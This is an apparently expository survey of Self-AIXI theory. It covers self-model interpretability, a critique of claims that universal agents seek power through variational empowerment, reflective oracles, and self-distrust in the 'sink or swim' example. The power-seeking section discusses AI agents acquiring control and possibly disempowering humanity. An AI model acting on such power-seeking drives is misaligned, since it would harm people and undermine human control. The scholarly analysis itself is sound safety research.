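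However, the tree search ran only 40 simulations per decision in 4×4 Grid and 200 in Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, whereas Veness and colleagues used 500 and 5,000 for near-optimal play. Kim and Lee acknowledge that Monte Carlo AIXI can play these games optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. Their returns covered at most 12 steps, and they set $N$ equal to $H$, which is below the minimum in their theorem. The comparison shows that skipping simulation can help in small domains with short horizons, but it did not include an agent with an explicit self-model, so it does not show how Self-AIXI's one-step rule would perform.

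## Claims about safety: an inspectable self-model and power-seeking (2023 to early 2025)

AIQI saves computation by omitting an explicit self-model. One reason to keep one, according to Catt and colleagues, is that people can examine it. They think keeping ζ separate from ξ makes Self-AIXI easier to interpret and verify than an agent that mixes the two. They argue from the design alone and do not say how to measure interpretability.

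### What an inspector could learn from ζ

Finding out what AIXI would do if its operators were about to switch it off requires running the whole expectimax search from that history. With Self-AIXI, researchers can give ζ the history and read off a probability for each action. Because ζ is separate from the environment model ξ, they can also investigate odd behavior by checking whether ξ predicted the wrong percepts or ζ predicted the wrong later actions.

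But ζ is only a forecast of the agent's choices. In the third lever game, an inspector who looked only at ζ would have thought each lever equally likely to be pulled first, although the agent was certain to pull the uncertain lever. Predicting that pull correctly requires $Q^\zeta_\xi$, which depends on the environment model. The forecast is also reliable only on histories like those the agent produces, which do not include a first attempt to switch the agent off.

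ζ may also be hard to read. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains all computable policies, ζ is a weighted sum over programs of every length. In the essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Wyeth argues that a short, elegant learning algorithm probably becomes inscrutable as it learns. He bases this partly on Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. The essay, which Wyeth describes as intuitive speculation, does not discuss Self-AIXI, but its point also applies to ζ. The update rule for ζ fits on one line, but an inspector who reads it learns very little about the policy that ends up with most of the weight.

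Catt and colleagues concede that a black-box predictor would void the guarantees on both interpretability and performance. This is a large concession because they propose using language models for ζ and ξ. If a single model predicts both actions and percepts, ζ and ξ are no longer separate either. Meulemans and colleagues regard current agents based on foundation models as joint predictors of this kind. The claim therefore applies best to small agents with readable predictors, such as the context trees of the 2023 experiment.

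### Empowerment and its lower bound

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, reach a more worrying conclusion about the same agent. They argue that universal agents seek power both because it helps them earn reward and because they have an intrinsic drive to keep control over what happens next. The second reason is new and depends on a quantity called empowerment.

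Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. For a sequence of $n$ actions and the observation that follows, it is

$$\max_{p(a_{1:n})} I(a_{1:n};o_n)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. An agent in a room with four doors, each leading to a recognizably different place, has 2 bits of empowerment. In a locked cell where every action leaves the view unchanged, it has none. It also has none if every door leads to one of the four places at random, because the outcome then varies without depending on the action.

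This definition assumes that the agent fixes its actions beforehand. If it reacts to what it sees, mutual information counts influence in both directions. For example, an agent that watches a series of coin tosses and names each result has actions that share a lot of information with its observations, yet it controls nothing. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, therefore follow a 2011 proposal by Capdepuy to count only the influence of actions on observations:

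$$I(a_{1:n}\to o_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}I(a_{1:i};o_i\mid o_{1:i-1})$$

This is called directed information. The rest of the mutual information runs from observations to actions, and Abel and colleagues use it to define plasticity, an agent's capacity to be shaped by what it observes.

Empowerment is expensive to compute because it requires the posterior $p(z\mid x)$, the probability that the agent took actions $z$ given the outcome $x$. Variational empowerment replaces this posterior with a learned guess $q(z\mid x)$. The derivation in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes a few lines and comes down to

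$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{q(z\mid x)}{p(z)}\Big]=I(z;x)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x)}\Big]\;\le\;I(z;x)$$

The subtracted term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the guess. It is never negative, so the left side is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound is exact when the guess equals the true posterior.

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers with equal probability, and a light shows which one with 90 percent accuracy. The mutual information between the lever and the light is 0.53 bits. If $q$ assigns only 70 percent probability to the lever the light indicates, the lower bound is 0.36 bits. As $q$ improves, the bound rises to 0.53 bits, which gives the agent a better estimate of its control over the light without increasing that control.

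An agent that seeks empowerment has to compare situations and move to the ones where it has more control. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used the bound to make this comparison. In small static worlds of at most 400 states, they found that the bound and the exact calculation gave matching maps of empowerment, so either would lead an agent to the same places.

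### The softmax version of Self-AIXI

Hayashi and Takahashi begin by turning action values into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the values and divides by their sum:

$$p(a\mid h)=\frac{\exp Q^*_\xi(h,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q^*_\xi(h,a')},\qquad q(a\mid h)=\frac{\exp Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a')}$$

The first distribution represents AIXI and the second represents Self-AIXI. A higher value always gets a higher probability, so an agent that always takes the most probable action under $q$ acts just as Self-AIXI would. An agent that sampled its actions from $q$ would behave very differently. If values lie between 0 and 1, it would choose the better of two actions with probability at most $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73, so it would not converge to AIXI.

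Hayashi and Takahashi keep the maximum but add a term to it:

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\Big\{Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*_\xi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}\Big\}$$

They call the new term a regularizer, meaning a penalty that keeps a learner close to some reference. Here the reference is AIXI's policy $\pi^*_\xi$, so the term measures the mismatch between the self-model and AIXI, not between the self-model and the agent's own policy $\pi_S$. Their abstract presents it as an established part of Self-AIXI, but the 2023 definition is a plain maximum of $Q^\zeta_\xi$. They acknowledge as much further on, where they note that λ = 0 gives back the original agent. (For $Q^\zeta_\xi$ itself they use the faulty equation (3) of the 2023 paper.)

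To compute the added term, the agent needs AIXI's policy, but if it had that policy it would have no use for a self-model. The term's sign also looks wrong. Suppose $\pi^*_\xi$ gives action L probability 0.6 while ζ gives it 0.2, and the action values are 0.6 for L and 0.5 for R. With λ = 0.1, the term lowers the score of L to 0.49 and raises that of R to 0.57, so the agent takes R, the action AIXI favours less. Hayashi and Takahashi describe the term as nudging the agent towards AIXI, which would require a negative λ. They specify a positive λ when they introduce the rule and a negative one later in their appendix.

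They also say that the term drops out when $\pi^*_\xi$ is deterministic, because it is then the same for every action. This is true of the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\xi\,\|\,\zeta)$, which averages over actions, but the rule uses the ratio for each action, which still varies from one action to another.

### From the mismatch to empowerment

The next step is to connect this mismatch with the lower bound on empowerment. The bound subtracts a divergence between $p(z\mid x)$ and $q(z\mid x)$. Hayashi and Takahashi set

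$$p(z\mid x)=\prod_i\pi^*_\xi(a_i\mid h_{<i}),\qquad q(z\mid x)=\prod_i\zeta(a_i\mid h_{<i})$$

where the products run over the $k$ actions in $z$. Variational empowerment then becomes

$$I(z;x)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*_\xi(\cdot\mid h_{<i})\,\|\,\zeta(\cdot\mid h_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

so a self-model closer to AIXI means higher variational empowerment. The algebra before and after the two substitutions is sound, and the result depends on the substitutions.

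The substitution replaces the posterior $p(z\mid x)$, which is the probability of the actions given what they led to, with the product on the right, which is the probability that the agent would choose those actions given only what it knew at each step. If the light in the lever example were perfectly accurate, an observer would know afterwards which lever the agent had pulled, so the posterior would be 1. The agent's policy gives each lever a probability of ½, so the ratio of posterior to prior is 2, which corresponds to the agent's 1 bit of control. After the substitution, the ratio is ½ to ½, and the measured control is zero.

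This holds beyond the example. If $x$ consists of the percepts, the posterior equals the product of policy probabilities only when the directed information from actions to percepts is zero, meaning the agent has no influence on its percepts. Putting the product into the formula for mutual information gives $\mathbb{E}[\ln(\prod_i\pi^*_\xi(a_i\mid h_{<i})/p(z))]$, which is the directed information from percepts to actions. In Abel and colleagues' terms, this measures plasticity, not empowerment.

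Hayashi and Takahashi write the outcome as a history, which in their notation includes the actions. The step still fails on this reading. The history determines the actions, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the agent's choices, and its maximum is the same in the locked cell as in the room with four doors.

The substitution also requires the self-model ζ to equal the softmax $q$ as well as predict the agent's actions. If ζ learns that the agent always takes the maximizing action, the probability it gives to that action approaches 1, but the probability given by a softmax over bounded values cannot.

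Hayashi and Takahashi base their argument about curiosity on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to keep a quantity called free energy low. They write free energy as the divergence between $p$ and $q$ over actions and outcomes together. They split it, approximately, into a prediction error and a remainder equal to minus the expression inside the lower bound, so lowering the remainder raises variational empowerment. They conclude that AIXI-like planning includes a drive to reduce uncertainty. But their formula minimizes over $q$, so it describes fitting a predictor to data and gives the agent no reason to gather more. AIXI does explore, as it did with the uncertain lever, but only when the information raises its expected reward.

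### Whether the mismatch disappears

Hayashi and Takahashi state that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\xi\,\|\,\zeta)$ goes to zero as the agent learns, and that variational empowerment is then at its maximum. They rely on the 2023 paper's convergence theorem but don't mention the sensible off-policy condition. That theorem covers the original agent, and it concerns values, which can be equal even when policies differ. Suppose two actions, left and right, are always equally good. AIXI may always take left and Self-AIXI always right. As ζ learns Self-AIXI's behavior, it gives left less and less probability, so the divergence grows without limit even though both agents are optimal.

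So learning $\pi_S$ is not enough to remove the mismatch. The mismatch disappears under the further assumption that ζ comes to match AIXI's policy. The added term is then zero for every action AIXI might take, and the agent has no incentives beyond those of the original Self-AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi use "the maximum of variational empowerment" to mean the point where the lower bound becomes exact, and the agent's actual control there may be large or small.

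### Does the agent seek power?

Hayashi and Takahashi have stated their conclusion with varying confidence. In a summary of *Universal AI maximizes variational empowerment*, posted under the same title on the forum LessWrong, they write that agents like AIXI "unavoidably" exhibit power-seeking. In *On the Controllability of AGI*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2025) write that curiosity "could" induce it. No published reply seems to have examined the first paper's derivation. One reader who commented on the LessWrong summary welcomed the research direction but did not discuss the mathematics. Kim and Lee, who also modify Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions, do not discuss the paper among related work.

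Hayashi and Takahashi give the example of a choice between a region with many possible actions and one with few, where both bring the same short-term reward. Suppose, for instance, that one room has eight switches that each light a different lamp, and another has eight switches that do nothing. Both rooms give a reward of 0.5 per step, whatever the agent does. The first offers 3 bits of empowerment and the second none. Self-AIXI as first defined values both rooms at 0.5 and is indifferent between them. If the second room gave 0.51, both it and AIXI would choose that room. Hayashi and Takahashi add that the region with more control has more potential for valuable strategies later on. If it does, it also has a higher expected reward, and the agent is seeking power for the familiar instrumental reason that power helps it get more reward.

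The version with the added term does not prefer the first room either. Its rule contains the mismatch between $\pi^*_\xi$ and ζ but not the mutual information, the only part of the expression meant to measure control. A real empowerment bonus would make an agent prefer the first room, but the designer would have built in that preference by adding the bonus.

The instrumental reason does apply to Self-AIXI, with a qualification that Hayashi and Takahashi do not discuss. Suppose one of the eight live switches gives a reward of 0.8, the other seven give nothing, and the agent knows which is which. AIXI enters that room at once. Self-AIXI values the room by what ζ predicts it will do there. If ζ predicts a random switch at every step, the room is worth only 0.1, and the agent prefers the dead room at 0.5. It prefers the live room once ζ gives the right switch a probability above 0.625. Because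 Self-AIXI values options by how well it expects to use them, it may pass up power early on that AIXI would take.

AIXI does not necessarily seek power either. One of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors could keep it following a policy that earns a little reward and never acquires anything. Whether power increases reward depends on the prior and the environment, which the empowerment argument does not specify.

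Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an argument from power-seeking to catastrophe must show both that power would serve an agent's goals and that the agent cares so little about the consequences that it would accept disempowering humanity to get it. The second claim is partly true of Self-AIXI by definition, since it gives weight to harm only if the harm lowers its expected reward. The protection this gives people depends on what the reward measures.

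## Finding a policy class that contains the agent (2015 to 2025)

An inspector can learn something from ζ only if ζ learns to predict the agent. The merging theorem guarantees this when the agent's own policy π_S is in the class $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate policies. Catt and colleagues assumed that it is, but gave no example of such a class. The assumption is circular because the class determines ζ, ζ determines the action values, and the action values determine π_S, which must itself be in the class.

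The class of all policies contains π_S, but it is uncountable, so no mixture can give every member a positive weight.

### One agent is easy to include, all of them are not

In the lever games, neither the responsive candidate nor the random one matched the agent's own policy. Adding that policy to the class, with equal starting weights for all three candidates, changes ζ. This could change the agent's policy, and the new policy might again be missing from the class.

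That doesn't happen here. In the first game, the estimated value of opening with the safe lever rises from 1.235 to about 1.238, because ζ now predicts a better second pull. The value of opening with the uncertain lever stays at 1.229, because that pull would rule out the new candidate. The agent still opens with the safe lever, and the later games also go as before.

The same reasoning applies to any Self-AIXI agent that never randomizes. Under ξ, π_S is never worse than ζ, so adding π_S to the mixture cannot lower the value of the action it takes. Taking any other action rules out π_S, so the values of those actions stay the same. The agent therefore behaves as before, and its policy class now contains its own policy.

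But this class is designed for one agent. A second agent with the original two candidates and a starting weight of 0.9 on the responsive one would assign probability 0.95 to a good second pull. That is above the threshold of 6/7, so it would open with the uncertain lever in the first game, and its policy is not in the class. Adding that policy creates a larger class with new priors, each of which defines another agent. A more useful class would contain the agents for every reasonable prior over the class itself and still be small enough to average over.

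Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game whose beliefs give some weight to one another's actual strategies end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Beliefs that meet this condition are hard to find.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example of a policy class that contains a best reply to any prior over its policies. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The class contains policies that cooperate until some step $t$, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the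 best reply.

### Why ordinary programs are not enough

An obvious large class is the lower semicomputable policies, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. With suitable weights, a weighted sum of these policies is also lower semicomputable, so ζ is no harder to approximate than the policies it combines.

The problem arises when the agent has to pick the best action. Suppose a program's estimates so far are 0.50 for the left lever and 0.48 for the right, and both can still rise, so the right lever might end up ahead. To approach π_S from below, the program must eventually raise the probability of one lever above ½, and it can never lower it again. But it cannot determine when the estimates have stopped changing. (The estimates may also fall, because predicting the next action means dividing one rising number by another.) So π_S need not be in the class. Wyeth sums up this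 obstacle as "AIXI is too smart for AIXI to be able to understand it", and Meulemans and colleagues identify the same obstacle for their agents.

A more powerful device may not solve the problem. A program with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether an ordinary program will ever stop, can predict ordinary programs. But it cannot in general predict other programs that use the oracle, and an agent that relied on the oracle would be such a program. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) therefore defined a device that can answer questions about programs that use the same device.

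### How a reflective oracle avoids contradiction

A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$, given that $T$ may itself consult the oracle. Write $T^O(1\mid x)$ for that probability and $O(T,x,p)$ for the probability that the oracle answers yes. For programs that always produce an output, which is either 0 or 1, the requirement is

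$$O(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } T^O(1\mid x)>p\\ 0 & \text{if } T^O(1\mid x)<p\\ \text{any number from 0 to 1} & \text{if } T^O(1\mid x)=p\end{cases}$$

Without the third line, a program could create a contradiction by querying the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then doing the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the third line allows any answer at that threshold.

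The coin need not be fair. With a threshold of 0.3, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.7, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, again exactly at the threshold.

A program can still estimate a probability closely. It can ask about ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on, halving the range of possible values each time, so ten queries narrow the probability to within a thousandth. But it can't establish that the probability equals some exact number, because the answers at that threshold may be random. A program would need that exact value to contradict its own forecast.

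Some programs run forever without producing an output. Suppose one outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle then picks some number between 0.3 and 0.5 and answers every query as if the program output 1 with that probability. In effect, it divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs however it likes, so that every program defines a proper probability distribution. (This is the version that Wyeth and colleagues use. Leike and colleagues let the oracle randomize anywhere in the range.)

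### Existence and approximation

Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that one set of answers can be right about all programs at once, even though changing an answer changes what the programs do.

An infinite table can describe a reflective oracle by giving every query a probability of yes and every program a probability of outputting 1. To revise a table, each program's new entry is computed from its next step of computation and the old entries. A query's new entry is 1 if the old entry for its program is above the query's threshold, 0 if it is below, and any probability if the two are equal. A table describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own permitted revisions.

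An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires, among other things, that any blend of two permitted revisions is also permitted, and that the permitted revisions do not jump abruptly as the table changes. Both conditions hold because the permitted answer is 0 when a program's entry is below $p$, 1 when it is above $p$, and anything from 0 to 1 when it equals $p$. If only 0 and 1 were allowed, there would be no fixed point, because of the program that contradicts its own forecast.

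This proof does not show how to find the answers, but Leike and colleagues gave a search procedure that approaches them. At stage $k$, the search assigns each of the first $k$ queries a multiple of $2^{-k}$ as its answer, then runs the programs for $k$ steps to check that the answers are consistent. If they pass, it goes on to stage $k+1$, where each earlier answer may change by at most $2^{-(k+1)}$. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries different earlier answers.

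Because each stage has finitely many options and a reflective oracle exists, the search eventually stops going back past any given stage. An answer from stage 10 can then change by at most $2^{-10}$ in total, or about a thousandth, but nobody can tell whether the search has already gone back to stage 10 for the last time. The result is limit-computable, meaning that a program produces guesses that converge to the right answer, with no bound on the error at any given time.

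Leike and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle, because its random answers give too little information.

### Putting Self-AIXI in its own class

Let $\mathcal{P}_O$ be the class of all policies that a program with access to a reflective oracle $O$ can compute. It includes every computable policy. The oracle completes programs that fail to halt, so every program defines a policy and there is no need to determine which ones halt.

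Wyeth and colleagues first show that this class contains a suitable ζ. If the weights sum to 1, ζ can be an ordinary Bayesian mixture. Simplicity weights are harder because they sum to less than 1 and a program can only approximate them from below. For these, they write a program that computes the mixture's next prediction by querying the oracle about the program's own earlier predictions, which it needs to update the weights. The oracle then fills in the missing probability. The resulting ζ may not be exactly a Bayesian mixture, but it dominates every policy in $\mathcal{P}_O$, which is enough for merging.

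Next, the agent needs to choose an action. A program with the oracle can calculate ζ's predictions to any precision. If it can do the same for ξ, it can also calculate $Q^\zeta_\xi$ to any precision, by adding up rewards as far as some horizon and using the discount factor to bound the rest. But if two actions have exactly equal values, a program that keeps calculating digits until one comes out ahead will never stop, and the agent will never act.

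The oracle solves this with a single query. To compare actions $a$ and $b$, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big[\,1+Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)-Q^\zeta_\xi(h,b)\,\big]$$

and asks whether this is greater than ½. If $a$ is worth 0.62 and $b$ is worth 0.60, the probability is 0.51, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes $a$. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer either way, which does no harm because both actions are optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares each new one with the best so far. The whole procedure is a program with access to $O$, so π_S belongs to $\mathcal{P}_O$.

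This argument gives two theorems, which differ in the environments they cover:

- Theorem 30 applies to any environment class with a dominant ξ whose predictions a program can calculate to any chosen precision without the oracle. There is then a dominant ζ in $\mathcal{P}_O$, and a Self-AIXI policy π_S for ζ and ξ that is also in $\mathcal{P}_O$.
- Theorem 31 lets environments use the oracle too. If ζ is dominant for $\mathcal{P}_O$, and ξ is dominant for the class of all environments that a program with access to $O$ can compute, then $\mathcal{P}_O$ again contains a Self-AIXI policy for them.

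Theorem 30 is the more limited of the two because there is no way to list all environments with computable predictions, so no such ξ covers them all. Wyeth and colleagues call it somewhat less interesting for that reason. Theorem 31 avoids the problem because the oracle completes environments as well as policies, which requires keeping track of whether a program is supposed to produce actions or percepts. The resulting environment class contains every computable environment, as well as environments in which other agents use the same oracle.

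### Why the agent has to randomize

Both theorems give a policy π_S that may be random. A fixed rule such as "take the left lever if the two are equal" would require the agent to recognise an exact tie, which it cannot do using the oracle.

In some environments, randomness is unavoidable. Suppose the agent knows that its environment will query the oracle about whether the agent is more likely to choose heads than tails, then give a reward of 1 for tails if the answer is yes and for heads if it is no. Only the immediate reward matters. If the agent were certain to choose heads, only tails would be rewarded, so it would do better to choose tails, and vice versa. The only consistent outcome is that the agent chooses each with probability ½ and the oracle's answers make the two equally valuable. Fallenstein and colleagues proved more generally that when agents in a game choose actions through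 a reflective oracle, each taking the others into account, they play a Nash equilibrium, and any randomness in their strategies comes from the oracle.

Randomness also explains how the class avoids earlier impossibility results. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in many repeated games, no class of policies can have all of a certain set of desirable properties. One of these is that for every random policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the random one gives at least some minimum probability. As Wyeth and colleagues point out, $\mathcal{P}_O$ lacks this property. With two actions, it contains a policy that at step $t$ does the opposite of what the $t$-th program in the list would do. Every deterministic policy in the class appears somewhere in the list, so at some step it takes an action that this policy rules out.

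### What the two theorems are worth

The theorems improve on adding one policy by hand because a single class works for every permitted ζ and ξ. Wyeth thinks that once a class contains π_S, most other details of reflective oracles don't matter for Self-AIXI's convergence. The proof uses the oracle only to show that policies, environments and mixtures can be combined without leaving their classes.

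No part of the construction can run on a computer, however. With a limit-computable oracle, a program can approximate the predictions of ζ and the agent's choices, but it cannot compute how accurate these approximations are at any stage. There are also many reflective oracles, which may complete the same non-stopping program differently, and the theorems give no basis for choosing among them.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that separate players would all use the same oracle, but they consider a common oracle sensible for a single agent that models itself and its environment. The real environment only has to belong to the class, which contains every computable environment, so it doesn't have to consult an oracle.

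Showing that the policy class contains the agent does not prove the sensible off-policy condition, which Wyeth and colleagues do not address. Theorems 16, 18 and 21 of the 2023 paper therefore still depend on an unproved assumption.

### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues object to the way a reflective oracle treats programs that never stop. Suppose a mixture has three programs: one with weight ½ that outputs 1, one with weight ¼ that outputs 0, and one with weight ¼ that runs forever. A reflective oracle can split the third program's weight between the two outputs in any proportion, so the mixture may give 1 any probability from 0.5 to 0.75. The split does not depend on how simple the programs are, although simplicity was supposed to determine the prior.

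Their alternative, the reflective universal inductor, is a mixture ρ over programs that generate actions and percepts together, encoded as bits. Its oracle answers whether ρ itself, instead of an individual program, gives the next bit a probability greater than $p$ after a given history. The programs in ρ can also query this oracle about ρ. As before, the oracle may randomize when the probability equals $p$. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle exists for every lower semicomputable prior that gives all the programs positive weight.

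In the example, ρ gives the bit 1 a probability of 0.5 and the bit 0 a probability of 0.25. Meulemans and colleagues suggest reading the remaining 0.25 as the probability that the universe, including the agent, ends. If another bit arrives, the program that runs forever loses all its weight.

This is closer to Solomonoff's original theory, but the practical gain in prediction is small. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the arbitrary completions of a reflective oracle do not prevent convergence in computable environments or invalidate the usual bound on total prediction error. Their own construction may also involve arbitrary choices, since they do not know whether a given prior determines ρ uniquely.

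Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor also requires every agent that uses it to start from the same prior, because it answers questions about one particular mixture. This doesn't affect an agent on its own, but it rules out games between agents with different priors, which a single reflective oracle can support.

The other drawback comes from a restriction that the existence proof needs. Before writing each bit, a program must calculate a limit on its number of oracle queries without consulting the oracle, and then stay within that limit. A bounded number of queries is enough to calculate a probability to a given precision, but exact optimal planning over an infinite horizon may take infinitely many. Meulemans and colleagues therefore use agents that plan $k_t$ steps ahead at step $t$ and accept any action whose estimated value is within $\epsilon_t$ of the best. They prove that, for any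 computable choice of $k_t$ and positive $\epsilon_t$, ρ covers the program formed by such an agent and an environment that obeys the same restriction.

An agent like Self-AIXI loses little by this, since it maximizes over only its next action. It can set $k_t=1$ and estimate its action values accurately enough to choose an action within $\epsilon_t$ of the best. Exact ties are then no longer a problem, because the agent can take either of two actions whose values are that close.

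## When the agent does not trust its own later actions (July to November 2025)

If the policy class contains the agent, the self-model ζ learns to predict what the agent does, but it can still be wrong about what the agent would do after an action the agent never takes. The sensible off-policy condition rules out this problem by assumption. In July 2025, Wyeth described a simple case in which the condition fails. In November, Meulemans and colleagues proved that it fails for some Solomonoff mixtures, and that an agent does not need the condition if it plans further and further ahead.

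### Sink or swim

Wyeth credits the case to a contributor known as Diffractor. An agent on one island would rather be on another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to drown. The best policy is to jump in and swim, but an agent that is unsure whether it would swim may never jump.

To put numbers on this, suppose the agent knows its environment completely and γ = 0.9. Staying on the island gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Jumping gives nothing on that step. The agent then chooses once between swimming, which gives a reward of 1 on that step and every later one, and sinking, which gives 0 forever. The self-model has learned that the agent stays, and it gives probability $p$ to swimming after a jump. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

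$$Q(\text{stay})=0.5,\qquad Q(\text{jump})=0.9\,\big[p\times1+(1-p)\times0\big]=0.9\,p$$

Self-AIXI jumps only if $0.9\,p$ exceeds 0.5, so $p$ must be above 5/9, or about 0.56. At $p=0.5$ a jump seems worth only 0.45, so the agent stays forever. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action once it is in the water, so it values the jump at 0.9 and jumps at once.

The off-policy condition requires the self-model's shortfall from the optimal value after the worst next action to be less than 1/γ (about 1.11) times its shortfall after the agent's own action. On the island, the optimal value is 0.9 and the predicted behaviour is worth 0.5, a shortfall of 0.4. In the water, the optimal value is 1 and the predicted behaviour is still worth 0.5, a shortfall of 0.5. The ratio is 1.25, so the condition fails.

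Other numbers give the same result. Let staying give a reward of $c$ per step, with $c<\gamma$ so that jumping is the better choice. If the agent refuses to jump, then $\gamma p\le c$, and the shortfall in the water is

$$1-p\;\ge\;1-\frac{c}{\gamma}=\frac{\gamma-c}{\gamma}$$

The shortfall on the island is $\gamma-c$. The ratio is therefore at least 1/γ whenever the agent refuses, and the condition fails.

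The argument does not depend on islands. The proof of Lemma 15 bounded the shortfall at any history by the gain from one more maximization plus γ times the worst shortfall one step later. Once the self-model has caught up with the agent, the gain is close to zero, so the worst shortfall one step later is at least about 1/γ times the present one. If the agent has also settled into a routine in which its own shortfall stays constant, the ratio cannot fall below 1/γ. Assuming the condition therefore means assuming that the agent never settles into a routine worse than the best one available. This supports Wyeth's complaint that the condition comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion.

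Wyeth compares the agent on the island to an AIXI agent that avoids exploring because its environment might contain traps. The island case seems more jarring. AIXI lacks information that might be dangerous to get, whereas the agent on the island knows everything about the world and fails to act only because it doesn't trust its own later actions.

### Why staying never corrects the doubt

The agent learns more about itself over time if its own policy is among the candidates, but not in the respect that matters.

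Suppose ζ has two candidate policies. The first stays on the island and would swim if it were ever in the water, as the agent would. The second chooses at random everywhere. The first starts with 99 percent of the weight. Each time the agent stays, the random policy's weight roughly halves, because the first policy gives staying probability 1 and the random policy gives it ½. After twenty steps the random policy's weight is about one in a hundred million, and ζ predicts the agent's future actions almost perfectly.

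The first candidate still gives a jump probability zero. When the agent evaluates a jump, Bayes' rule removes that candidate and leaves the random policy with all the weight, so $p$ stays at 0.5 however many steps the agent has taken. The agent keeps receiving 0.5 per step when it could receive 1, even though the policy class contains the agent and the merging theorem applies in full.

With more candidates, $p$ depends on the policies that jump. If most of the weight among them belongs to policies that then swim, the agent will trust itself to swim and will jump. Whether it jumps depends on the prior, because an agent that stays collects no evidence to distinguish the policies that swim after jumping from those that sink.

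### How much self-trust would be enough

Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with an assumption that is easier to interpret. He worked with an agent that has one joint mixture ρ over actions and percepts and, like Self-AIXI, maximizes only over its next action. His theorem concerns a deterministic environment μ. For every ε > 0 there is supposed to be a δ > 0 such that, if

$$\rho\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\mu^{\pi_S}$$

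then the agent's policy comes within ε of the optimal value in μ. The agent would not have to believe that it behaves well. It would only have to be confident that it is the kind of agent that maximizes one step at a time, and that it will remain so.

If the self-model is exactly right at every history, the agent's policy satisfies the Bellman equation for the optimal value, so it is optimal. Wyeth wanted to show that a small error in the self-model causes only a small loss. His first lemma was meant to show that the agent never values an action much below its optimal value. The proof starts from the value of taking an action and then following the agent's own policy. It replaces the policy's next choice with a maximum over actions, then does the same for each later choice up to a finite depth. If every replacement were valid, the result would be nearly the optimal value.

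Wyeth later added a note to the essay calling the theorem broken. The agent may underestimate actions it does not take, which would make the maxima in the expansion wrong. He thinks "cooperative oracles" might repair the proof but does not believe the theorem as it stands.

The two-candidate agent on the island shows how badly it can fail. If the agent's true policy has weight 1−δ and the random policy has weight δ, the theorem's assumption holds, with ρ formed from the known environment and ζ. However small δ is, a jump would shift all the weight to the random policy, so the agent stays where it is, 0.4 below the optimum. The inequality limits ρ's predictions along the agent's own path but not after a jump, because $\mu^{\pi_S}$ assigns probability zero to a jump.

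Part of Wyeth's argument is about how self-trust survives experience, and the gap does not affect this part in the same way. In a deterministic environment, percepts can never be evidence against the hypothesis $\mu^{\pi_S}$. The agent's own actions can, but only when two actions tie and the agent picks one at random. A hypothesis that happened to predict that pick with certainty then gains weight relative to the true one. Self-trust would therefore usually last if it started high enough. But a designer would have to create that trust by raising the prior weight of one hypothesis, which Wyeth finds clumsy. He would prefer to state the agent's knowledge of itself as a logical proposition, perhaps using a method by Hutter and others for assigning probabilities to logical statements.

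### A Solomonoff mixture that violates the condition

Two candidate policies make a very small class, whereas a Solomonoff mixture includes every program. It therefore also includes policies that jump and swim, and it might give them more weight if they are simpler. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that the off-policy condition holds except for some exotic environment classes. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this with a task that resembles the island.

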